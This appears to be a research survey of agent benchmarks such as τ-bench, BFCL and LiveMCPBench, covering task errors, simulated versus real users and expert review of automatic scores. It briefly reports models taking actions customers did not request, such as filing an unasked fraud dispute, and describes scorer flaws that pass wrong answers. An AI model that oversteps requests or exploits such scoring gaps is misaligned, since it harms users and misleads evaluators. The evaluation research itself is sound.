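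A version of the policy with step-by-step workflows slightly improved scores in the normal and no-user settings but lowered them when the model already had the plan. Barres and colleagues suggest that the two sets of instructions confused the models.

### Banking and voice in τ³-bench

τ²-bench left the airline and retail answers largely uncorrected. τ³-bench, released in March 2026, includes fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra credits many of them to Amazon's audit and others to outside contributors, including Anthropic. The fixes correct recorded answers, remove ambiguities and tighten the scoring, so an airline or retail score from before March 2026 isn't comparable with a later one.

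The new banking domain tests whether a model can find the rules it needs. The prompt contains the whole policy in the older domains, but in banking the policy is spread over 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens. The documents cover internal procedures and products such as savings accounts and credit cards. On average, a task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. Some tools appear only in the documents, so the model has to find them there.

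In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The model must find the policies for both requests and recognise that one affects the other. Later the customer makes a claim that contradicts the policy, and the model must refuse. If it skips a step or takes the steps in the wrong order, the final database is wrong.

GPT-5.2 had the best score at launch, 25.5%. Giving models the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% doing its own searches. It made 9.1 searches per task, fewer than GPT-5.2's 19.4, but its searches were more precise, and it searched again when the customer mentioned something new. Weaker models often searched once at the start and relied on what they found.

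Models also failed by taking actions the customer hadn't asked for. Some ordered a replacement card, as the task required, but then also filed a fraud dispute. Comparing the final databases catches this mistake, which the telecom domain's narrower tests might miss.

The voice test has the model handle a phone call. The simulated caller may have an accent, a noisy background and a poor connection, and can interrupt or say "uh-huh" while the model is speaking. Sierra tested voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI:

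| System | Conditions | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text models with reasoning | Text | about 85 |
| Text models without reasoning | Text | about 54 |
| Voice systems | Clear audio, no interruptions | 31–51 |
| Voice systems | Realistic audio and interruptions | 26–38 |

In the March 2026 results, many calls failed at the identity check. If the system misheard one letter of a name or email address, it couldn't find the account, and the rest of the call failed too. On 1 May, Victor Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, wrote that in about eight months voice systems had closed most of the gap to text models without reasoning. The gap to text models with reasoning was much larger to begin with.

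### Errors that remain

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, October 2026) adapts τ-bench for Japanese. It reports that six of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks were still invalid after the earlier revisions. One airline task limits the journey to three hours, but its recorded answer includes a flight that takes seven and a half. Another task asks for the total cost of upcoming flights, but its recorded total includes flights the customer had already cancelled.

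They found these errors by running every task three times with GLM-5.2, a large open model, and examining the tasks it failed at least twice. Like Yao and colleagues' original checks, this method would miss a wrong reference answer that the model happened to reproduce.

The errors greatly lower the scores of strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% of its runs on the six faulty airline tasks in English and 77.8% on the repaired versions in Japanese. The change of language is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the model's score on the unmodified airline tasks fell from 95.1% in English to 85.4% in Japanese.

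Auditors don't always agree on what counts as an error. Cuadron and colleagues treat exchanging an item for an identical one as a breach of the shop's policy, so they changed several recorded answers. Yano and colleagues found three tasks that required the model to refuse such an exchange. They concluded that the policy doesn't forbid it and changed the tasks to allow it. A model that made the exchange could therefore fail under one team's corrections and pass under the other's.

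Yano and colleagues also found a fault in how the harness computes scores. The harness treats an empty response, or a tool call in broken JSON, as a technical problem rather than a mistake by the model. It retries the task up to three times and leaves the run out of the average if the problem persists. An empty response therefore no longer passes, but it doesn't count as a failure either.

Discarding these errors from the harness's scores hardly matters for strong models, which rarely make them, but it can make a weak model look excellent. Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with an empty response and still scored 93.3%, the highest airline score of the 11 models tested. When Yano and colleagues counted these errors as failures, its airline score fell to 28.7% and its telecom score fell from 98.7% to 52.0%. Qwen3.5-9B's retail score fell from 86.7% to 72.2%.

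### Current scores

Sierra wrote in May 2026 that leading models routinely exceed 80% in the airline, retail and telecom domains. Their scores are now close together in Yano and colleagues' English results. The scores below average three runs and count empty and malformed outputs as failures, but they still include the faulty tasks.

| Model | Airline (%) | Retail (%) | Telecom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
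| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 | 88.9 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.3 | 85.4 | 97.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3 | 85.7 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.0 | 72.2 | 80.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.7 | 64.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.7 | 50.9 | 52.0 |

The airline domain no longer separates the best models. A model that failed all six faulty tasks and passed everything else would score 88%, and the top three models score within about a point of that. In retail, the same calculation gives a limit of 89.5%, and Qwen3.5-397B scores just below it. Models can pass some faulty tasks by luck, so these limits aren't strict, but a lead of a few points near them means very little.

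Scores have risen most in telecom, where the best was 49% in mid-2025 and three of the models above now exceed 97%. GPT-5.6 Sol trails them by more than 12 points, so the domain can still reveal a weakness in an otherwise strong model, but the top scores are too close to rank the leading models. All three older domains still separate small models from large ones.

Banking leaves much more room for improvement. GPT-5.5 had the best score in Sierra's May 2026 comparison of 11 model variants, at 37.4%. Its pass^4 was 20.6%, up from 9.3% for the best model in March. The comparison predates GPT-5.6 Sol and other recent models. In August, Pinecone (2026) announced that its document-search product had beaten systems that use only frontier models on this test. Pinecone sells the product, and its result measures the search system as well as the model.

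Readers also need to check what was tested when they use scores from Sierra's public *τ-Bench leaderboard*. The leaderboard marks a result as verified when the submission includes the full conversations and they confirm the reported score. In Amazon's τ-Bench Verified, "verified" describes the tasks instead.

Sierra has also started to test whether a model can build a customer-service agent instead of acting as one. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) give a coding model a business's records, existing code, a client with requirements and a limit on running costs. They then test the agent it builds in conversations with new simulated customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9% of these conversations, while agents written by experts passed 82.2%.

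## Simulated users compared with real people

A mistake by the simulated customer can change a τ-bench score even though the tested model is no better or worse. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer with real people, and a third checked how well simulated customers follow their instructions.

### How a simulated user can change a score

A simulated user can go wrong in ways that BFCL's scripted user cannot:

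- It gives information too early. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, quote a telecom customer who opens with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The tested model no longer has to ask who is calling.
- It gives information too late, or never. In an example from *TurnFlow* (2026), a user has a call at 4:30pm but leaves the office at 4:15pm. One simulated user asked for a schedule without mentioning the departure, so the model could not have noticed the conflict.
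- It departs from its instructions. Barres and colleagues describe an airline customer whose instructions were to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable. The simulated user told the model to look for other flights instead.
- It ends the conversation early. In one of their retail tasks, the model asked for a final confirmation before changing an order. The simulated user confirmed and wrote the stop marker in the same message, so the model never got to make the change.
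- It cooperates more than a person would. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compare two customers in an airline task where the model had trouble finding the right booking. A real person grew terse and repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and suggested another change the model could make in the meantime.

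A good model can fail because the simulated user ends the conversation early or forgets an instruction. A simulated user who helps too much can let a weak model pass, or can remove part of the test without changing the result.

Several teams have read conversations to count the simulated users' errors. Barres and colleagues did this for three domains of τ²-bench, *AURA* (2025) reports a count for the original airline tasks, and Sierra checked the newer banking tasks. An error counts as serious here if it can stop even a good model from completing the task.

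| Source | Domain | Conversations | With any user error (%) | With a serious user error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | Airline | 100 | 47 | 13 |
| Barres and colleagues | Retail | 50 | 40 | 12 |
| Barres and colleagues | Telecom | 50 | 16 | 6 |
| *AURA* | Airline | 50 | 22 | not given |
| Sierra | Banking | 194 | not given | 2 |

The readers may have applied different standards, so the lower error rate in banking doesn't prove that simulated users have improved. Many of the errors were harmless. In retail, 11 of the 20 were breaches of conversational rules, such as combining a tool call with a message.

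Simulated users' errors can help the model succeed, so counting only failed runs would miss some of them. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one violation by the simulated user in 48–61% of successful runs, depending on how the user was prompted. In retail, the simulated user broke a constraint in its instructions in 39–47% of conversations and ended 8–12% of them too soon. The paper's own simulator, which updates an explicit list of the customer's remaining goals before each message, cut the share of successful runs with a violation to 34%. A language model judged the violations. The simulated users were open models from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current commercial models.

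### People in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in τ-bench's retail tasks. The tested model was GPT-4o throughout.

The researchers ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so GPT-4o's average success rate across them was 50%. Each participant completed four tasks, and most of the nine groups had about 40 participants. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions so that these would not influence how participants wrote.

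With participants in the United States, GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time. That is only about five points below its result with the simulated user, but larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues therefore compared the two success rates at each of the six difficulty levels:

calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *h*ᵢ is the success rate with people at level *i*, *s*ᵢ is the rate with the simulated user, and *w*ᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, GPT-4o never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a 60% success rate with the simulated user, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

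Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. They picked tasks that had failed five times out of five, and some of these might have succeeded in a sixth run with the same simulated user. The selection is unlikely to explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, and repeating the runs with the simulated user would have been more likely to raise the 60% than lower it. But each level has only three tasks, so a single task that people find confusing could change the result considerably.

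The results also differed between groups of participants:

| Participants | Success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
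| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the lower-scoring group had only 22 people. Because the groups also differed in race, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between them. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

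The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people to see who had caused each failure. With simulated users, they blamed the tested model for 49% of the failures and the user for 40%. With real people, they blamed the model for 24% and the user for 62%. Some of these human mistakes may come from the experiment itself, because a participant can misread an assigned task, while a real customer knows what they want, even if they explain it badly.

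Changing the model that simulated the user also changed the score. On all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This range of nearly nine points is wider than the spread of the six best retail scores in Yano and colleagues' recent results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have met τ-bench's tasks in its training data, so GPT-4o's higher score with it as the customer may not be due to Sonnet's greater ability alone.

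### 451 people and 31 simulated users

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on all 165 airline and retail tasks from the original τ-bench. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer and collected 495 conversations, three per task. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks.

People wrote much shorter and less polite messages than GPT-4o did:

| Share of the customer's messages (%) | People | GPT-4o |
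|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contains a polite phrase | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Proposes a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the model asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it had no order number, and finished in three turns.

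Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four scores cover behaviour, one measures how closely the tested model's success rates with simulated users match its rates with people, and one measures how closely the simulated users' ratings match people's. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0, while comparing groups of people with each other gave 92.7. More capable models did not always simulate users more realistically. For example, GPT-4o scored 71.2 and the newer Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

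GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulated users, reaching 77.8%. It was lower with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

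The true gap could be larger. The researchers kept only the human conversations that passed a GPT-5 check for whether the participant had played the role and answered the survey properly. Screening makes sense for a controlled comparison, but it may have removed some of the careless or uncooperative behaviour that a company would meet in practice.

The participants and the simulated users rated the tested model after each conversation. As a simulated user, GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the interaction higher than people did. On a three-option question about whether the model felt human, its answers averaged 1.11 steps higher than people's, more than half the scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the model had completed the task.

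People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic scoring. They said the model had succeeded in 70.6% of the tasks that τ-bench marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes. Neither the people nor the scoring is always right, because a customer can be happy with a change that the policy forbids, and some of the original reference answers were wrong.

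### Keeping to the instructions

Jain and Sandhu released UserProxyBench in September 2026. It uses 375 tasks from the airline, retail, telecom and banking domains. GPT-5.5 is the tested model, and seven models play the customer. The tasks have an average of 5.7 criteria each for the customer's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria from the customer's private instructions and general rules, GPT-5.6 Sol checked them, and Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations.

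fidelity = conversations in which the user meets every criterion / all scored conversations

The percentages below are averages of the four domains.

| Simulated user | Score of GPT-5.5 (%) | User's fidelity (%) | Cost of the user per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6 | 86.4 | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9 | 61.2 | $0.025 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.7 | 84.5 | $0.018 |
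| Gemma 4 26B | 72.0 | 75.9 | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0 | 75.2 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4 | 59.9 | $0.014 |

GPT-5.5's score varied by 15.2 points depending on which model played the customer. Without GPT-5.4-mini as a customer, that range would be about half as large. Each pair of models ran each task only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

A tester can't tell from the tested model's score whether the simulated user was faithful. The simulated user committed a violation in 24.4% of the conversations that GPT-5.5 passed. In one of them, Gemma 4 26B, playing the user, wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool that does so. In telecom, GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the user, although Sonnet's fidelity was 47.4% and GPT-4.1-mini's was 73.7%.

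In most violations, the simulated user gave information too early, which its instructions explicitly forbid. Jain and Sandhu counted 480 of these cases and 134 departures from the customer's goal. The departures lowered GPT-5.5's success rate by an average of 52 points, compared with 4 for early disclosure. When a conversation succeeded despite early disclosure, GPT-5.5 had made about one fewer tool call, so the test was easier.

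The small effect of early disclosure on success weakens one explanation for the higher scores in Zhou and colleagues' study. They argue that simulated users create an "easy mode", partly by giving all the relevant information at the start. If doing so barely changes success, the mistakes people make as customers may explain more of the gap, although the two studies tested different models.

Opus 4.8 also made errors when grading the simulated users. In the telecom tasks, the reference solution lists the changes that the user must make to the phone, so a program can check whether the user made them. The program found 54 conversations with a missing change, and Opus 4.8 had passed the user on every criterion in 23 of them.

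### Faithful or lifelike

Fidelity measures whether a simulated user does what the benchmark's instructions require, which a realistic user may not do. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, many human participants caused failures by misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it, so they would have had low fidelity. A simulated user that writes long, courteous messages and reveals each fact at the right moment would have high fidelity but behave little like those participants.

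Some changes make a simulated user both more faithful and more believable. Telling it to wait until the model asks for a detail makes it behave more like the man with the air purifier. Stopping it from inventing facts about its phone also improves both.

Simulating users' mistakes realistically conflicts with τ-bench's scoring, because each task has one accepted outcome. If a simulated customer forgets to mention that a second order also needs a new address, the model fails even if it does everything the customer asked, because the final database is wrong. A benchmark could score the model on what the customer actually asked for, but τ-bench does not.

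Strict instructions can also forbid sensible behaviour. Zheng and colleagues describe a hotel task in which the customer must first ask for an expensive hotel and then choose the cheapest of the expensive ones. The model offered two hotels labelled expensive, and the simulated user picked the cheaper one. The judge counted this as a violation because the user had skipped a step, but most people would probably have skipped it too.

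A more lifelike simulated user doesn't always produce a more realistic score. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which GPT-5.2 had succeeded 61% of the time. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without an added persona, GPT-5.2's success rate differed from that figure by 21 points. Personas from an earlier method, PPol, made the customer score highest on one measure of natural behaviour but increased the difference to 34 points.

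Kantharuban and Mueller's method bases persona instructions on patterns in real conversations. It reduced the difference in success rate to 12 points and also made the customer harder to tell from a person, so the goals can be compatible. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, however, the method did not reduce the difference, which was already no more than nine points without a persona.

In Zhou and colleagues' results, too, the simulator with the lower calibration error did worse on the overall index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing the customer, had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people, but an overall index of only 60.3. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but a calibration error of 17.2 points.

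They also tried to make GPT-5-mini more lifelike by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same 50 tasks. But the share that were uncertain rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

### Why researchers still simulate users

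Simulated users are cheap. At Jain and Sandhu's prices, Gemma 4 31B could play the customer in all 375 tasks for less than $7. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four retail tasks. At that pace, people would need about 60 hours to do all 375 tasks once.

The low cost of simulated users makes broad comparisons possible. Zhou and colleagues ran 31 simulated users through the 165 tasks three times each, for a total of more than 15,000 conversations. Simulated users also suit measures such as pass^k, which need many attempts at each task, because a person who repeats a task already knows how it went.

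A tester can give every model the same simulated user, with the same prompt and settings. The simulated user's replies still vary, and testers can repeat the comparison only while the user model is available. Seshadri and colleagues could not use Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Anthropic had retired it in October 2025. Downloadable models avoid the problem of retirement.

Tests with a simulated user that is too easy may still rank models correctly if the user is about equally easy for all of them. The human studies do not show whether this is true, because each tested only one model with its participants. Zhou and colleagues suggest first comparing many models with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

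### What to report about the user model

Anyone who publishes a score from a test with a simulated user should state:

- The exact model and version that played the user. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 from April 2025 in τ²-bench, while NVIDIA's configuration for the same benchmark uses a Qwen model by default. Inspect Evals labels its τ²-bench results with both names, GPT-5 as the tested model and `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` as the user.
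- The user's full prompt. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to limit polite phrases, 11 of their 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. Yano and colleagues found fewer failures caused by the simulated user in another Japanese version of the benchmark, which gives the user a different prompt.
- The settings, including temperature (which controls how much a model's output varies) and whether the user model reasons before it replies. Barres and colleagues set the temperature to 0, and Jain and Sandhu set it to 1.
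- The number of runs and how much the score varied between them.
- How often the user made a serious error, who checked, and whether failed runs caused by the user count against the tested model.

Published conversations, like those on Sierra's leaderboard, let other people check the user's behaviour for themselves.

A company that wants to claim its model works for customers needs to test it with real people as well as simulated users. It should report who those people were, because success rates can differ widely between groups.

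## Automatic scores compared with expert review

Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study often disagreed with τ-bench's verdicts, but they saw only the conversation, as a customer would. An expert can also read the tool calls, their results and the changes to the database. In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published such a review of 496 runs on four benchmarks. The three experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%).

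### The review

Programs score BFCL v4 and τ²-bench. MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, which give the model tools through the Model Context Protocol, use an LLM judge. The MCP-Atlas judge checks which reference claims the response covers, while the LiveMCPBench judge reads the whole run.

| Benchmark | Scored by | Model tested | Runs | Disagreements | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | program | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8 |
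| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5 |
| BFCL v4 | program | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0 |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5 |

Neither kind of scoring was consistently better. StableToolBench's judge, which disagreed with human labels on 26% of answers, falls between the two judges here.

False negatives and false positives can cancel out in an overall score. In τ²-bench, eight of the 11 wrong verdicts were false negatives and three were false positives, so using the experts' verdicts would raise Kimi-K2.6's score by five runs, or 4.5 points. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't give this split for the other benchmarks.

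The three experts judged whether the model had achieved the user's goal. They spent 89 hours in total, or 10.8 minutes per run. If all three read every run, each spent less than four minutes on it on average, which is short for a conversation with many tool calls. They resolved their disagreements, but the paper does not report how many there were.

Each rate comes from a single model, and the choice of model can affect it. On the 70 tasks in Tool-Veritas, the team's own benchmark, the same scorer graded Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini. The experts disagreed with none of its verdicts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six of those on GPT-4o-mini. τ²-bench's lower rate may therefore be partly due to the model tested, Kimi-K2.6.

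### State differences in BFCL

Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 of BFCL's base multi-turn conversations, of which the official checker passed 25. In 20 of the 25 failures, the model left the simulated services in a different state than the reference solution did. In the other five, the model gave an empty response in one turn.

Some of the 20 were real failures, in which the model left out a required action. Others came from the checker:

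- The two states differed in something that had nothing to do with the request.
- A piece of text differed only in its punctuation.
- The checker compared a whole record when only some of its fields mattered.
- The checker stopped at a failed turn, before the model corrected its mistake in a later one.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 belong to each group. Whether a late correction should count is also debatable, because renaming a file one turn late may do no harm, but a mistaken share order may already have gone through. A model can also achieve the user's goal while making needless destructive calls, which CAREFUL-Bench counts separately.

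The 200 BFCL runs are a small part of version 4's 5,106 tasks, and the researchers do not explain how they chose them. All the faults they describe are in multi-turn conversations, so the 20% rate may not apply to the single-turn, web search or memory tests.

### A correct total and a disputed transfer

In one τ²-bench run, the user asked the model to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the model answered $708. It made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. The scorer marked the run as a failure because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that included reservations the user was cancelling.

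Vaghasiya and colleagues list this as a retail task, but it is almost certainly an airline task. Retail tasks concern orders from a shop. The user named reservations and asked for an upgrade, both of which are covered by the airline policy that Barres and colleagues used in τ²-bench. In October, Yano and colleagues reported errors that earlier revisions had missed, and one of them appears to be this error.

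The verdict was wrong whichever domain the task belongs to, but the domain mix-up makes the 9.8% rate harder to interpret. The 112 "retail" runs may include some airline tasks, or the example may come from another set of runs. The rate is plausible for retail, where Yano and colleagues found a similar share of invalid tasks. It should not be applied to the original airline tasks, about half of which have known problems according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

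In another run, the user asked to return two orders. The model transferred the user to a human agent without calling the return tool. The run passed automatic scoring because the expected final state was an unchanged database, but the experts judged it a failure.

Their verdict is less certain than the one on the $708 answer. If the expected database contains no returns, the task's writer may have thought the policy forbade them, in which case a transfer or refusal could be right. Or the writer may have left them out by mistake. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not say which. Checking whether the user's goal was met can't settle this, because some τ²-bench tasks require the model to refuse what the user wants.

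### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 95 everyday tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or searching for tickets, and 527 tools on 70 servers. Many answers depend on current news or prices, so the researchers could not record a fixed answer for each task. Instead, they wrote "key points", the subtasks a model must complete, and a judge model checks each run against them. The default judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with people on about 79% of runs.

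Vaghasiya and colleagues ran all 95 tasks 23 times with the same model and settings. The model passed 55 tasks (57.9%) in its worst run and 73 (76.8%) in its best. The mean pass rate was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

The 18.9-point gap between the best and worst runs depends partly on the number of runs, so the standard deviation is more useful. It implies that two runs of the same model would differ by more than ten points about one time in five. In Mo and colleagues' original results, nine of the 12 models scored between 39% and 53%. If those scores vary as much, the order of the nine is weak evidence of which models are better.

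Several things could change from one run to the next:

- The model could make different calls and write a different answer.
- The scorer asked a language model to write new key points for each task, so the same behaviour could face a stricter or looser standard.
- The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, could give a different verdict on a borderline run.

The 23 scores mix all of these. To isolate the judge, a researcher would have to score the same recorded runs repeatedly, first with fixed key points and then with regenerated ones. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge this but did not run the experiment.

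A rough calculation gives some idea of how unstable the verdicts were. If every task had the same 69.4% chance of passing, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points

The predicted spread between runs, 4.7 points, would be smaller if some tasks were reliably easy and others reliably hard. The observed spread was 5.4 points, higher than either case predicts. With only 23 runs, the difference from 4.7 could be chance, but the result still suggests that many verdicts were close to a weighted coin toss, or that something affected many tasks in the same run, such as an unavailable service.

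These results apply to one implementation of LiveMCPBench. The reruns used the scorer in OpenBench, a software package for running benchmarks. That scorer uses the human-written steps only if it fails to generate key points, and its judge is GPT-4.1-mini instead of DeepSeek-V3. In Mo and colleagues' tests, most judges agreed with people more often when they used generated key points, so generated points aren't necessarily less accurate. But generating them once and reusing them would remove one source of variation.

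### Tool-Veritas

Vaghasiya and colleagues designed Tool-Veritas to avoid the faults they had found. After each turn, a program checks a list of required conditions, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains an event:

completion = *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₘ

Each *g* is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a single unmet condition fails the task. τ²-bench's telecom tasks are scored in a similar way. An LLM judge may then assess qualities a program can't easily check, such as whether a confirmation was clear, but it can't overturn a failed condition. If a tool call returns an error, the model gets a limited chance to correct it, and the harness separately records any success that follows a correction.

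The team tested six models on 70 tasks each:

| Model | Passed by Tool-Veritas | Passed by experts | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 | 4 |

Tool-Veritas agreed with the experts on 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5%. All 19 disagreements were false negatives.

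This agreement rate is well above BFCL's 80%, but the comparison is not controlled, because the tasks and most of the models are different. The team also wrote its own tasks with this kind of scoring in mind, but reviewed the other benchmarks without changing them. Easy tasks also raise agreement. The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a scorer that passed every run would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time, more often than BFCL's checker did.

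Even a few disagreements between automatic scores and expert review can change a comparison between models. The experts passed 66 tasks each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, but Tool-Veritas put Sonnet four tasks ahead. Vaghasiya and colleagues treat the results as evidence for the scoring design, not as a controlled ranking of benchmarks. A fairer test would apply both kinds of scoring to the same runs.

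### Tools that do not do what they report

A check of the final state is only as good as the simulated tools that produce it. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared tools' descriptions with their code. They examined 34 tools meant to change data in four benchmarks, 19 of them in τ²-bench, and confirmed seven faults. Two were in τ²-bench:

- In telecom, `refuel_data` adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description says the line must be active, but someone had disabled that check in the code. When the researchers called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 GB and created an $80 bill.
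- In the airline domain, `cancel_reservation` does not make the cancelled seats available again. A log message admits this, but the model never sees it.

The reference solutions for 1,120 of the 2,285 generated telecom tasks call `refuel_data`. None of them calls it on an inactive line, so a model that follows the reference solution won't trigger the fault.

To test whether the scorer would detect the fault, Bellibatlu and colleagues altered all 1,120 solutions to suspend the line just before adding the data and resume service afterwards. The scorer passed every altered run. When the researchers restored the missing check, the tool did not add the data and the scorer failed every run. The scorer can therefore reward an action that the tool's description forbids. But the researchers wrote these sequences, so the result doesn't show how often models add data to a suspended line. The standard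 telecom test also uses only a small selection of the generated tasks.

The seat fault did not change any verdicts. When the researchers added a booking and its cancellation to the airline solutions, the runs failed with or without a repair to the fault, because the extra booking had already made the database differ from the expected one.

A more serious case is MedAgentBench, which tests models on simulated health records. When a model asks to change a record, the tool replies that the request has been "executed successfully", but the code changes nothing. The scorer uses that reply as evidence of success. The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, but nothing the model reads mentions it. The published success rates on these tasks, which reach 71.33%, measure whether the model sent a correct request. An expert who relied on the transcript would see the same false confirmation.

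A tool may still have faults even if an automatic check finds none. In τ²-bench, the researchers' checking program could not evaluate 96 of 180 checks because its test calls never reached the relevant state. It also missed most of the faults the researchers deliberately inserted. They had found nearly all the real faults by reading the code. They reported the τ²-bench problems to its maintainers on 12 September 2026.

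### Requirements that scorers leave out

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks in which a model applies written rules. Most consist of questions about subjects such as tax and law, but two require the model to act in simulated workplaces.

In one WorkArena++ task, the model must schedule requests with gaps of no more than one hour. The scorer checks for the label "tight", but the task is labeled "tight priority". As a result, the scorer accepts gaps of up to 24 hours, and it passed a schedule with a two-hour gap.

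In one TheAgentCompany task, the model must tell three managers how much their equipment will cost and whether a $10,000 budget is enough. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the expected totals but reversed all three budget decisions, and the replies still received full marks. Changing one total by a dollar cut the score to 0.25. τ-bench, which searches replies for required text, has a similar weakness.

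The researchers wrote these schedules and replies by hand, so they show what the scorers accept but not how often models make such errors. The researchers also chose which cases to examine, so their findings can't be used to estimate either benchmark's error rate.

Xiao and Cai found a different fault in versions of τ³-bench's banking tasks before 1.0.1. The database used for scoring included a log of tool calls, so an extra lookup could make a run fail even if it left all the bank's records correct. When they added an account lookup to one reference solution, it failed under the old version and passed under the new one. Solutions that left out a required account opening, or opened an account the customer hadn't requested, failed under both.

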